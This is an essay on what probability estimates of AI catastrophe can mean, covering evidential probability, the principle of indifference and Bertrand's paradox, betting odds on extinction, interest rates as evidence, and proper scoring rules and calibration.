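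One of his examples is Holocaust denial. A denier may be consistent and certain, but the claim is still improbable on the evidence, including the denier's own. Since people can know only what is true, a false belief is never evidence, however firmly someone holds it. True evidence can still mislead. If someone skilfully frames a woman for a crime, facts about fingerprints and witness statements can make her guilt highly probable. People can also be wrong about what their evidence is. A zoo visitor who sees a mule painted to look like a zebra wrongly thinks he knows that he saw a zebra.

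Williamson warns against treating pieces of evidence as weights on a scale. Suppose someone picks a whole number from 1 to 100 at random. A reliable device reports that it is either 50 or an odd number below 50, so the probability that it is odd is 25/26. A report that it is either 50 or an odd number above 50 would, on its own, give the same probability. But the two reports together imply that the number is 50, so it can't be odd. Similarly, two facts that each make a catastrophe more probable could together make it less probable.

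How much a fact raises the probability of a claim is different from how probable the claim is overall. In *Probability and Inductive Logic*, Eagle (2023) identifies a claim's overall support with its probability given all the evidence. A worrying test result could raise the probability of extinction tenfold, but only from 0.1% to 1%.

On Williamson's theory, two people with different knowledge can give different figures without either being mistaken. Hubinger presumably knows things about Anthropic's unreleased models that outsiders don't, so his evidence could support 10% while theirs supports 5%. But the theory is less helpful about mathematical facts. If evidential probabilities obey the standard axioms, a conjecture that mathematicians later disprove had a probability of 0 all along, even if most of what experts knew seemed to favour it.

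Williamson also declines to say how anyone could measure P. He thinks it is sometimes best to theorise with a vague but powerful notion and refine it along the way. His theory therefore explains what it would mean for Hubinger's 10% to be wrong, but not how to find the right number.

### Dividing up the possibilities

The oldest method for choosing initial probabilities is the principle of indifference, which Keynes named but did not accept in its simple form. Under this principle, alternatives are equally probable if we know of no reason to favour one over another. This works well if a prize is behind one of three doors and we have no idea which.

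If we give every alternative the same probability, the probability of AI catastrophe depends on how we divide up the future. If the alternatives are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", it is 50%. If they are "extinction", "permanent loss of control without extinction" and "neither", it is 67%, because two of the three are catastrophes. If we then divide "neither" into ten kinds of acceptable future, it falls to 2/12, or 17%.

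Keynes illustrated the problem with a book of unknown colour. If "red" and "not red" are equally probable, the book has a 50% probability of being red. By the same reasoning, black and blue also have a probability of 50% each, and the three add up to 150%. He proposed applying the principle only to alternatives that we cannot divide further into ones of the same kind. This excludes a claim and its denial, because "not red" includes black, blue and many other colours. It also excludes all three ways of dividing the future of AI, because we can always divide "neither" or "extinction" again. The restriction therefore removes the contradiction but does not give catastrophe a probability. Keynes accepted that many probabilities have no numerical value.

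A similar problem arises with quantities that vary continuously. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot, and we know nothing else about their sizes. If every length is equally probable, there is a 1/2 probability that a cube's side is at most half a foot. But such a cube has faces of at most 1/4 of a square foot and a volume of at most 1/8 of a cubic foot. The probability is therefore 1/4 if we treat every area as equally probable instead, and 1/8 if we treat every volume as equally probable.

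The risk of AI catastrophe can likewise be stated per year or per decade, and two people who both claim to know nothing about it can reach different probabilities depending on which they use. Someone who treats every value of a constant yearly risk as equally probable should give catastrophe a 91% probability within ten years. Laplace's rule gives the same figure before any safe years have been observed. Someone who instead treats every value of the ten-year risk as equally probable should give it 50%.

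### Bertrand's chords and Jaynes' straws

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known problem of this kind in 1889. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then draw a chord (a straight line joining two points on the circle) at random. What is the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle? There are at least three answers:

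- **1/2**, if every distance between the chord and the centre is equally probable, because the chord is longer whenever this distance is less than half the radius.
- **1/3**, if one end of the chord is fixed and the other is equally likely to be anywhere on the circle. The triangle with a corner at the fixed end divides the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer only if it ends on the far one.
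- **1/4**, if the chord's midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere inside the circle. The midpoint then has to fall within a smaller circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area.

Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, argued that 1/2 is the only correct answer. Edwin Jaynes, a physicist, imagined someone throwing long straws at a circle on the floor. Bertrand did not specify the circle's size or exact position, so if the problem has a definite answer, the answer can't depend on them. Jaynes showed that if the probabilities are the same from every direction and for every size of circle, then

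P(distance from the centre is less than r) = (r/R)^q,

where R is the radius and q is some positive number. The second method doesn't fit this formula for any q. The first fits it with q = 1 and the third with q = 2. Moving the circle slightly leaves the probabilities unchanged only if q = 1, so the probability that the distance is less than R/2 is 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague threw broom straws onto a five-inch circle, and the lengths of the chords in 128 successful throws closely matched this distribution.

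Jaynes concluded that we should be indifferent between equivalent problems rather than between events. This is an improvement because the problem's symmetries then determine how to divide up the possibilities. But in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, Drory (2015) shows that each of Bertrand's three answers follows from Jaynes' own method if one imagines a suitable way of selecting chords. He also describes a simple experiment that supports a different answer from Jaynes'.

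In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Shackel finds exactly two strategies for resolving the paradox. The first is to argue that Bertrand's words describe several problems, each with its own answer. The second, which Jaynes used, is to argue that they describe a single problem with one answer. Shackel argues that the leading attempt at the first strategy, by Louis Marinoff, fails.

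Jaynes admitted that he couldn't solve a problem about a mixture of water and wine that is at least half wine. If every proportion of wine is equally probable, the probability that the mixture is at least three-quarters wine is 1/2. If every ratio of water to wine is equally probable, the probability is 1/3. AI catastrophe is more like this problem than Bertrand's problem with the straws. Moving the circle a few inches doesn't change Bertrand's problem, but moving the development of AI ten years earlier or to another country could change the risk.

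### Whether more data would help

Bayesians often reply that the choice of initial probabilities, or priors, matters less as evidence accumulates. A 2026 post on LessWrong, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, argues that this won't happen for AI catastrophe. It calls a probability canonical if it stays much the same across all reasonable scientific frameworks, given the available evidence. The probability of a huge asteroid hitting Earth is canonical, although nobody has seen such an impact, because telescopes and the physics of orbits lead everyone to similar estimates.

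The post's first argument concerns evidence. Bayes' theorem implies that

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂),

where H₁ and H₂ are rival hypotheses. If H₁ predicts disaster once superintelligence exists and H₂ predicts that all will be well, both predict that nothing terrible happens before then. The fraction is therefore 1 for every safe year before superintelligence, and the odds never change.

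The post also explains why ideal reasoners could start with very different odds. They might favour simple hypotheses by halving a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in the shortest computer program that expresses it. But the length of the program depends on the programming language. The post compares these languages to the outlooks of Yudkowsky, who has likened advanced AI to an asteroid, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has likened building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition. Disaster might take a longer program to describe in one language than in the other, and even a small difference in length can matter. Seven bits, fewer than computers normally use to store a letter, change a hypothesis's weight by a factor of 128. That is more than the factor of 99 between odds of 1 to 1 (50%) and 1 to 99 (1%).

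New evidence could even widen the gap between the two sides. If an AI system finds many security flaws, one side might conclude that AI is getting out of control, while the other might expect the shock to bring regulation and make everyone safer. According to the post, the gap will therefore probably grow and shrink over time instead of closing steadily.

A commenter objected that strong evidence is common. The inhabitants of a planet that had never been hit by a meteor could still work out what a Moon-sized one would do to it. Similarly, people who argue about AI catastrophe appeal to facts about algorithms, economics and politics, which others can investigate. The commenter thought a reasoner with unlimited patience could settle the question using information available today, perhaps by simulating a million civilisations as they build superintelligence. The post's author replied that computing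 power can't replace missing data, and that everyone accepts the same physics for the meteor, whereas people disagree about what would cause an AI catastrophe.

The argument about safe years is correct for hypotheses on which only future systems are dangerous, as in Hubinger's worry, but it fails for others. If the risk were a constant 10% per decade, the probability of a thousand safe years would be only about 0.003%. A thousand years of safe AI would therefore be strong evidence against that hypothesis, contrary to the post's claim that even this would not wash out the priors. An audit that dangerous systems often fail and safe ones always pass would also change the odds, before any catastrophe happened.

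Part of the dispute also concerns settled facts. The post allows its ideal reasoner unlimited computing power, so the reasoner could run any fully specified training method and examine the resulting system. Reasoners with different priors would then agree about the result. The author's reply is stronger on questions such as how governments would react, where the reasoner may lack the necessary data. The commenter's simulation assumes that this data is available.

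The post's second argument is about how the event is defined. Many people define existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential. No finite stretch of history can establish that the loss is permanent, because humanity might still recover later. A computer program that sorts simulated futures into "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" has to answer after a finite time, so it will misclassify some of them. The post proves that reducing these errors requires adding ever more information to the definition, and that no computation can supply this information. People with different frameworks may then end up calculating the probabilities of different events.

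The second argument doesn't affect Hubinger's figure, because observation could in principle settle whether humanity had gone extinct by the end of 2036. It does affect Christiano's 46% for humanity irreversibly messing up its future, but an event can have a probability even if no finite observation would settle whether it happens. If someone tosses a fair coin for ever, the probability that it eventually lands only heads from some point onwards is 0, although no finite number of tosses could settle whether it does. The argument is therefore a good reason to choose an event with a date, but a weaker reason to think that permanent loss has no definite probability.

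The post's remedy is for the two sides to agree on warning signs, such as an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources by itself. They would have to agree beforehand that the event must happen before any catastrophe and that seeing it should make both sides more worried.

### Two informed people at 1% and 50%

Uniqueness is the view that a body of evidence permits exactly one rational credence in a claim, and permissivism is the view that it can permit more than one. Keynes' theory leads naturally to uniqueness, while Ramsey's leads to permissivism, as does the orthodox Bayesian view that people need only obey the probability axioms and update correctly on new evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, those requirements allow someone to be certain that a particular sentence rules the universe, and most permissivists would want further rules.

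Suppose one researcher puts the probability of extinction by 2036 at 1% and another puts it at 50%. Uniqueness allows both to be rational if they have different evidence. If they have the same evidence, uniqueness implies that at least one of them has misjudged it, and if that evidence supports 8%, both have. Permissivism allows both to be rational even with the same evidence, but they may not be. A moderate permissivist might think that the evidence permits anything from 3% to 20%, and would then reject both figures.

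In 2005 the philosopher Roger White argued that permissivism makes rational belief look arbitrary. If the researcher at 1% thinks that 50% would be just as rational, it seems she could just as well choose between them by tossing a coin. Miriam Schoenfield replied in 2014 that people have their own standards for weighing evidence and expect those standards to lead them closer to the truth than other standards would. The researcher can therefore regard 1% as the better estimate while admitting that someone with different standards could reasonably give 50%. Whether this answers White depends on whether she has more reason to trust her standards than her colleague has to trust different ones.

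Strict uniqueness is hard to accept for AI catastrophe, because it requires a single correct starting point, and neither Carnap's measures nor the principle of indifference has identified one. But this doesn't make every figure reasonable. The researcher who says 50% may have counted the same argument twice, and the one who says 1% may have ignored a plausible route to disaster. Each can point out such mistakes without knowing the right number.

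## Betting odds when the winner cannot collect

Ramsey rejected Keynes' relation between evidence and conclusion. In "Truth and Probability" he instead proposed measuring people's confidence by the risks they are willing to take. If Hubinger's 10% is a credence in this sense, one could in principle check it by offering him bets, but nobody who wins a bet on human extinction can collect.

### Credence as a price

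The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti wrote in 1937 that a person's probability for an event is "revealed by the conditions under which he would be disposed to bet" on it (quoted in Baccelli 2019, *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*). Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the United States and China sign a treaty on AI next year, and nothing otherwise. If someone would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at 30 cents, her probability for a treaty is 30%.

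Ramsey thought this method was sound but inexact, because an extra dollar matters less to a rich person and because some people enjoy gambling. He therefore measured how much people value things first. His method starts with an "ethically neutral" proposition, one whose truth the person doesn't care about in itself, such as that a coin will land heads. If she doesn't mind whether the better of two prizes goes with heads or with tails, her credence in heads is one half. If she is then indifferent between B for certain and a toss of the coin for A or C, the value of B is halfway between theirs. Once enough outcomes have values, suppose she is indifferent between B for certain and a bet that gives her A if some proposition is true and C if it is false. Her credence in the proposition is

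(value of B − value of C) / (value of A − value of C).

If A is worth 100 to her, B 30 and C nothing, her credence is 30%.

The prices people freely choose for bets may break the axioms of probability. Suppose someone is 60% confident that there will be a treaty and also 60% confident that there won't. She would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if there is a treaty, and another 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if there isn't. Exactly one ticket will pay, so she is certain to lose 20 cents. If she were 40% confident of each, a bookie could buy both tickets from her for 80 cents and collect $1. Philosophers use the term "Dutch book" for a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

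The addition rule works the same way. Suppose she gives 30% to a first treaty between January and June, 30% to one between July and December, and only 50% to one during the year. The bookie sells her the first two tickets for 60 cents in total and buys the third from her for 50 cents. She must hand over any payment she receives, so she ends up 10 cents poorer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that prices that violate the axioms always allow a Dutch book. R. Sherman Lehman and John Kemeny proved the converse in 1955, that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss to someone whose prices obey the axioms.

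She could avoid the loss by refusing to bet, and a generous bookie could reverse every bet and guarantee her a profit. The argument is more convincing if we treat the loss as a symptom of inconsistency, as Ramsey and de Finetti did. The two treaty tickets together are worth exactly $1, and she values them at $1.20 only because she considers them separately. Even then, the argument is too strict about mathematics. Before October 2026, someone with 90% credence in the Exponential Time Hypothesis would have paid 90 cents for a ticket that could never pay, but nobody knew enough to exploit the mistake.

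### A ticket that pays on extinction

Suppose a ticket pays $1 if humanity goes extinct by the end of 2036. Nobody could spend the dollar, so the ticket is worth nothing to a buyer, whether they think extinction is 1% or 99% likely.

This is an extreme case of a general problem. Let p be someone's credence in an event, a the value to her of an extra dollar if the event happens, and b its value if it doesn't. She agrees to pay x for a $1 ticket on the event, and all payments take place on the day the bet is settled. She gains 1 − x dollars if the event happens and loses x dollars if it doesn't, so she is indifferent when p·a·(1 − x) = (1 − p)·b·x, or

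x/(1 − x) = p/(1 − p) × a/b.

The odds a bettor will accept are the odds implied by her credence, multiplied by the value of money to her if the event happens relative to its value if it doesn't. Suppose her credence is 10% and money is three times as useful to her if the event happens. She will then pay up to 25 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it happens. Someone with a credence of 25%, for whom money is equally useful either way, will pay the same amount. If the event is extinction, money is worth nothing to her if it happens, so she will pay nothing for the bet at any credence below 100%.

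For a ticket on survival, b is zero instead, and the same reasoning gives a price of $1. The two prices add to $1, so they satisfy the axioms and no bookie can exploit them. People who expect doom and people who think AI is harmless could therefore quote the same consistent prices.

Economists call this problem state-dependent utility, because the value of a prize depends on the state of the world in which someone receives it. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane illustrated it in 1990 with two currencies. In a version with invented numbers, Anna is indifferent between £1 if there is a treaty and £1 if there isn't, and everyone knows that a pound will be worth $2 after a treaty and $1 otherwise. If pounds are equally valuable to her in both cases, her credence in a treaty is one half. But she is also indifferent between $2 if there is a treaty and $1 if there isn't, so if dollars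 are equally valuable to her in both cases, her credence is one third, even though her choices are the same.

The mathematics is short. Expected utility is a sum of terms of the form p(s) × u(s), where s is a state of the world, p(s) its probability, and u(s) the value of what the person receives there. For any other probabilities q that are above zero,

p(s) × u(s) = q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] × u(s),

so someone with credences q and suitably adjusted values would make exactly the same choices. Choices fix only the product. In 1954 Savage had derived a unique set of credences from a person's preferences, but he could do so only by treating the value of a prize as the same in every state. Edi Karni called this a convention that the axioms do not imply. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, give axioms for preferences in which values depend on events, and the credences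 are then no longer unique.

Baccelli argues that Ramsey's ethically neutral propositions don't remove the problem, because assuming that such a proposition exists largely assumes the answer. Human extinction is also far from ethically neutral. Jacques Drèze suggested that choices can identify people's credences when they can influence the event, because how hard they try to do so is further evidence. Baccelli thinks there are other solutions, but his assume that the person cares what she receives in every state. Someone choosing between sums of money doesn't care what she receives after extinction, and Savage's theory gives probability zero to any state in which she doesn't care what she receives.

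### Paying first

The usual solution is to pay the pessimist in advance. Econlib (2012) described "uninsurance policies", under which people confident of disaster would take money now and repay it if the disaster didn't happen. The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Yudkowsky in January 2017. According to Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he paid $100 up front, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if "nonaligned AI" has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. The world doesn't count as ended while biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", so Caplan would win even if AI had taken permanent control of the survivors. He would also win if someone deliberately used an obedient AI to kill everyone.

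Let p be the believer's credence that the world will end in the required way, and r the yearly rate at which she discounts future money for reasons other than catastrophe. Since the debt rises with inflation, r is a real rate, after inflation. She gains from the bet if

100 > (1 − p) × 200 / (1 + r)¹³,

which means that p must be above 1 − (1 + r)¹³/2. At a rate of 2%, she gains only if the risk exceeds about 35%. At 7%, $200 in thirteen years is worth about $83 today, so she should accept even if she thinks the risk is zero.

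In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports a second bet, with Greg Colburn. Colburn received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date. He must repay in less than four years, so his acceptance is much better evidence of pessimism.

| Real discount rate | Risk needed, 2017 bet (13 years) | Risk needed, 2026 bet (4 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
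| 4% | 17% | 42% |
| 5.5% | about 0% | 38% |
| 7% | none | 34% |

Even if we knew a bettor's discount rate, we could infer only that his credence is above the figure in the table. Yudkowsky also may not have been trying to profit. According to the bet's terms, he hoped to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning abilities" to keep the world from being destroyed. Caplan saw the bet mainly as a wager that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in thirteen years. He thought rates that high were very unlikely, but much more likely than Yudkowsky's doomsday.

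The bet is almost the same as a loan, because extinction cancels ordinary debts too. Someone who borrowed $100 at a real rate of 3% would owe $147 after thirteen years, instead of the $200 owed under the bet. Anyone able to borrow on those terms should prefer the loan, however certain they are of extinction. Accepting the bet is therefore evidence about someone's credence only if they can't borrow more cheaply and aren't betting for publicity.

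The sceptic also risks default, since the believer might die, go bankrupt or refuse to pay, and someone who expects the world to end has little reason to save. If there is a 20% chance of default in a surviving world, the break-even risk at a 2% discount rate falls from 35% to 19% for both sides. The sceptic should then refuse the bet if he thinks the risk is above 19%, and the believer, if she expects to default that often, gains from it if she thinks the risk is above 19%. Econlib identified the borrower's trustworthiness as the main barrier and suggested lawyers and insurers as a remedy. But security can defeat the purpose of the bet. To guarantee $200 in thirteen years at 2%, the believer would have to set aside $155 today, leaving her $55 less to spend before the end than if she had never bet. A house works better as security because she can go on living in it.

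Paying the believer in advance gives her money she can use, but her choice still depends on both her credence and what money is worth to her in each future. If she can put only half of the $100 to good use before the end, the break-even risk at 2% rises to 68%. But if she expects AI to make survivors so rich that repaying the $200 would hurt only half as much, she should accept even at zero risk.

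### Prediction markets and interest rates

Prediction markets let people trade tickets of this kind with strangers. On a question about extinction by the end of 2036, the owner of a "yes" share can gain only by reselling it before extinction. A "no" share pays $1 in about ten years. If safe bonds yield 2%, nobody should pay more than 82 cents for it, because 82 cents in bonds would also grow to $1. The price of "yes" could therefore be as high as 18 cents even if every trader thought extinction impossible, as long as someone held those shares for fun or in the hope of reselling them. Traders who fear extinction would make the same comparison, since bonds and "no" shares would both be worthless to them if it happened. If the market paid interest on deposits, this discount on "no" shares would disappear and the price of "yes" should fall to about zero, regardless of what the traders believed.

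Loans are a much larger market. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term real interest rates would be high. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Lenders would then demand more interest in both cases. A standard approximation for the real rate is

r ≈ ρ + h + γg,

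where ρ is people's impatience, h is the yearly probability of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, growth is 2% and there is no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. Growth of 10% would raise it to 11%.

Chow and colleagues pointed out that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating its likelihood. The first possibility relies on the efficient market hypothesis (the "EMH" of their title), which holds that prices already reflect the available information.

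A 10% risk of extinction over ten years is about 1% a year, so even if every investor agreed with Hubinger's minimum, interest rates would rise by only about one percentage point. Government borrowing or a change in saving habits could easily hide that. A 50% risk over ten years would add about seven points, which would be hard to miss. Low rates are therefore good evidence that most investors don't put the risk of extinction in the next decade at 50%, but weak evidence about whether they put it at 10%.

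A high interest rate would also be difficult to interpret. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, a later paper by Chow and colleagues, found that both aligned AI, which would accelerate growth, and unaligned AI, which would risk extinction, would raise rates. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, adds a third cause. In his model, the wealthier a household is when transformative AI arrives, the more AI labour it controls afterwards, so households compete for wealth beforehand. This competition raises one-year rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without it. If he is right, low rates are even stronger evidence that investors don't expect transformative AI soon, but high rates would not show that anyone fears extinction.

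Other replies question whether expecting AI must raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI produced more of what people already buy, they would have less reason to save. But if it led to something entirely new, such as a treatment for ageing, they might save as much as possible to afford it. Another objection is that people who fear extinction may still plan for the futures in which they survive, since their plans make no difference otherwise. People may behave this way, but money saved is still wasted if everyone dies, so the risk gives them some reason to spend more now.

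Even if the formula is correct, a small group of pessimists can't move the rate far, because they can borrow only as much as lenders allow. But they can bet that other investors will come to agree with them. If the real rate on a thirty-year bond with a single final payment rises from 2% to 3%, the bond's price falls by about a quarter. Someone who had bet against the bond would profit while there was still time to spend the money.

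### Bets on earlier events

That trade pays out before any catastrophe, so the winner can collect. Other bets make collecting possible by using events that people would survive. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes a bet with Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, by the end of 2044, the world economy has plausibly changed in one of several dramatic ways, one of which involves a fourfold increase in real output. Caplan judges whether this has happened. Karnofsky expects a dramatic change but is undecided about whether it will be good or bad, so the bet is about how much AI will matter, not how dangerous it is.

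Bets on policy would relate more closely to the danger. Someone who fears AI could bet that the United States will halt construction of new data centres before 2030. But money is probably more useful to her if the halt happens, because she then expects to live longer. If her credence in a halt is 20%, and she values money three times as much if it happens, the formula for ticket prices implies that she would pay 43 cents. Anyone who took that price as her credence would get more than twice the true figure.

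Bets are a much better measure of her credence in events that make little difference to the value of money, such as an AI system passing a particular test next year. But these bets don't measure her credence in extinction. To work that out, she also needs the probability of extinction if the system passes and if it fails, and nobody could collect on a winning bet on extinction in either case. Forecasters have the same problem when they use earlier events to check their estimates.

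### Credence without bets

People evidently differ in how likely they think extinction is, so a credence can't just be a disposition to bet. If it were, these difficulties suggest that nobody would have a credence in extinction, or that everybody's would be zero. De Finetti may not have intended to define credence by betting. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, argues that by an "operational definition" he meant a way of measuring opinions that exist before any bet. De Finetti worried that the changing value of money and a cunning bookie could distort the results. A measurement can be distorted only if the thing measured is something other than the result, so, as Lina Eriksson and Hájek observed, such worries make no sense if betting defines the opinion.

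On Berkovitz's interpretation, de Finetti also assigned probabilities only to events that someone could verify. Extinction before 2037 fits this condition awkwardly, because people could verify that humanity had survived, but no one would be left to verify that it had died out.

Ramsey held more broadly that beliefs guide action, and remarked that whenever we go to the station we are betting that a train will run, even though no bookmaker is involved. His 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief* moved further from psychology and treated the laws of probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. On this view, a credence is whatever number serves as the probability in a person's decisions as a whole, including where she works, what she campaigns for and whether she saves for a pension. Credences are still hard to infer from decisions, because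 a researcher who gives extinction a 1% probability and cares a great deal about future generations may work on AI safety just as hard as one who gives it 10% and cares less. The economist Robert Nau concluded that true probabilities make sense only as a basic notion, which people disclose by saying what they think.

Caplan has objected that he never met a doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years. Someone with Hubinger's minimum would gain little by doing so. If she gives extinction 10% over ten years, borrows at a real rate of 3% and discounts at 2%, her expected gain is less than $1 per $100 borrowed. If she had to borrow at 4%, she would expect to lose money. Someone who gives extinction 50% would expect to gain about $45 per $100 borrowed at 3%, so the objection applies more strongly to them. But they may still choose not to borrow because they care about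 their creditors, about their family if the world survives, or about being taken seriously when they warn people of the danger.

A thought experiment can define a forecaster's credence in human extinction, p, without using money. A genie offers to decide humanity's fate by spinning a wheel that causes extinction with a known probability w and otherwise guarantees survival. If extinction has value D to her and survival has value S, leaving the future alone is worth pD + (1 − p)S, and spinning the wheel is worth wD + (1 − w)S. As long as she prefers survival, she should spin if w is below p and refuse if it is above. The point at which she switches is therefore her credence, whatever the values of D and S. This works because both options have the same two outcomes, whereas a bet adds a prize that is worthless if humanity goes extinct. She must assume that survival would be equally good with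 or without the wheel, and she must not object to gambling with humanity's fate as such. Since nobody can offer her the wheel, we would still have to take her word for where she would switch.

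## Whether one probability can be right or wrong

Even if the genie's wheel showed that a forecaster's credence in extinction by 2036 was exactly 10%, we would still want to know whether 10% was right. People often object that nothing could make 10% right or wrong, because it is compatible with both extinction and survival.

*Probabilities are single-case, or nothing* replies that predictions about long series have the same problem as predictions about single events. If someone tosses a fair coin 15,000 times, we expect the share of heads to be between 48% and 52%. The probability that it falls outside that range is about one in a million. We dismiss that possibility for the same reason that we don't expect someone with one ticket to win a million-ticket lottery, which is a single draw. Anyone who tests a probability by counting outcomes therefore still relies on the probability of one event,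 that the whole series is unrepresentative. On this view, a probability statement is about what we can reasonably expect.

The reply shows that single events are not special, but it is more useful for judging extreme probabilities than moderate ones. If a forecaster gives an event one chance in a million and it happens, we have good reason to doubt the forecast. If the forecast was 10%, we have much less reason, since about one in ten events with that probability happens.

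### Four standards

People can mean at least four things when they call a probability right. Suppose a machine picks one of two bent coins at random. One has a 90% chance of landing heads and the other 10%. The machine picks the coin that favours heads, but nobody can see which one it picked. Ann gives heads a 50% chance, Ben guesses 90%, and Cara gives 5% on a hunch. The coin lands tails.

If being right means stating the outcome correctly, "it will land heads" was wrong, but none of the three said that. If it means matching the chance, Ben was exactly right. If it means fitting the evidence, Ann was right, because nothing she knew favoured either coin. If it means being accurate, or close to what happened, Cara did best.

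A critic of Hubinger's 10% also has to choose among these standards. The chance of extinction is unknown and may not exist, and the Principal Principle can't be used to find it. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) describes methods for comparing forecasts with the actual probabilities of events rather than their outcomes, but these methods are for a sequence of forecasts. The remaining standards are evidence and accuracy, which can conflict. *On Individual Risk* (2014) discusses whether the outcome of the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden justified, in any sense, Barack Obama's 55% probability that it would succeed. The raid succeeded, so 90% would have been more accurate, but its success doesn't show that the intelligence available beforehand supported 90%.

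### Scoring a forecast

In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, Joyce (1998) explains accuracy using Richard Jeffrey's distinction between guesses and estimates. Someone guessing how many hits a baseball player will get in ten attempts wants the exact number, while someone estimating it wants to be close and may sensibly say 3.27, although nobody can get 3.27 hits. Joyce treats a credence as an estimate of a truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. On this view, a credence of 10% is never exactly right, but it can be closer to the truth than another credence.

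Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a measure of closeness for weather forecasts. If q is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the Brier score in its simplest form is

(y − q)².

Lower scores are better. The logarithmic score is another common penalty:

−ln(probability the forecaster gave to what happened).

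Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster expects the lowest penalty if she reports her true credence. To prove this for the Brier score, suppose her credence is p and she reports q. Her expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

She can't change p(1 − p) by choosing a different report, and (q − p)² is smallest only when q equals p, so the rule is strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) explain in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that this is why such rules encourage forecasters to be honest and careful.

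Some natural penalties are not proper. If the penalty were the distance between y and q, someone with a credence of 10% would expect a penalty of 0.1 × (1 − q) + 0.9 × q, or 0.1 + 0.8q. She would minimize it by reporting 0%, which would give no warning.

### 10% against 1%

Suppose one forecaster gives extinction by the end of 2036 a probability of 10% and another gives it 1%. Their penalties would be as follows.

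| | Humanity survives | Humanity goes extinct |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, 10% forecast | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Brier score, 1% forecast | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| Logarithmic score, 10% forecast | 0.105 | 2.30 |
| Logarithmic score, 1% forecast | 0.010 | 4.61 |

If humanity survives, the forecaster who said 1% gets the better score under both rules. But survival is very weak evidence that she was the better forecaster. She gave it a probability of 99% and her rival gave it 90%, so it favours her by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1 to 1. Someone who had thought the two forecasts equally credible should now trust hers with a probability of about 52%. Extinction would favour her rival by 0.10/0.01, or 10 to 1. (The gaps between the logarithmic scores are the natural logarithms of these ratios.)

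Proper scoring rules ensure only that the better-informed forecaster can expect to score better, and a single outcome can easily go the other way. Even if there is a true chance of catastrophe and it is exactly 10% per decade, a forecaster who said 1% has a 90% chance of getting the better score after the first decade. If that forecaster and one who said 10% repeated their figures every decade, and the decades were independent, humanity would have to survive for about 250 years before the evidence favoured the lower figure by 10 to 1. Höltgen (2026) points out in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that statisticians designed proper scoring rules for comparing people who make forecasts repeatedly.

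Forecasts of human extinction can be scored only if humanity survives, and in that case a forecast of 0% would score best. This problem is less severe for milder catastrophes, because if AI killed a million people, the survivors could work out whose forecasts were better.

### Calibration

Weather forecasters avoid relying on one outcome by checking their calibration, the match between their probabilities and actual frequencies, over many forecasts. Experienced forecasters are fairly well calibrated. But Dawid notes in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that calibration isn't enough to make forecasts good, because anyone can achieve it by announcing the long-term frequency of rain every day.

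Of the two calibrated rain forecasters described earlier, the one who always says 30% has an average Brier score of 0.21, and the one who says either 60% or 0% has 0.12. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones.

Calibration can even give people a reason to ignore evidence. Joyce imagines someone who gives 90% to each of two claims, because he has strong evidence for them, and 50% to each of two others. He then learns that exactly two of the four claims are true. The sensible response is to stay confident in the first two and lower his confidence in the others to nearly zero. But if he only wanted to be calibrated, he could guarantee perfect calibration by giving all four claims 50%.

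A single event provides almost no evidence about calibration. If a forecaster gives 10% to only one event, the frequency among her 10% forecasts will be either 0 or 100%. Höltgen notes that a lone forecast can come close to the observed frequency only if it is itself near 0 or 100%. By this measure, if humanity survived, the 1% forecast would look better calibrated than the 10% forecast simply because it is lower.

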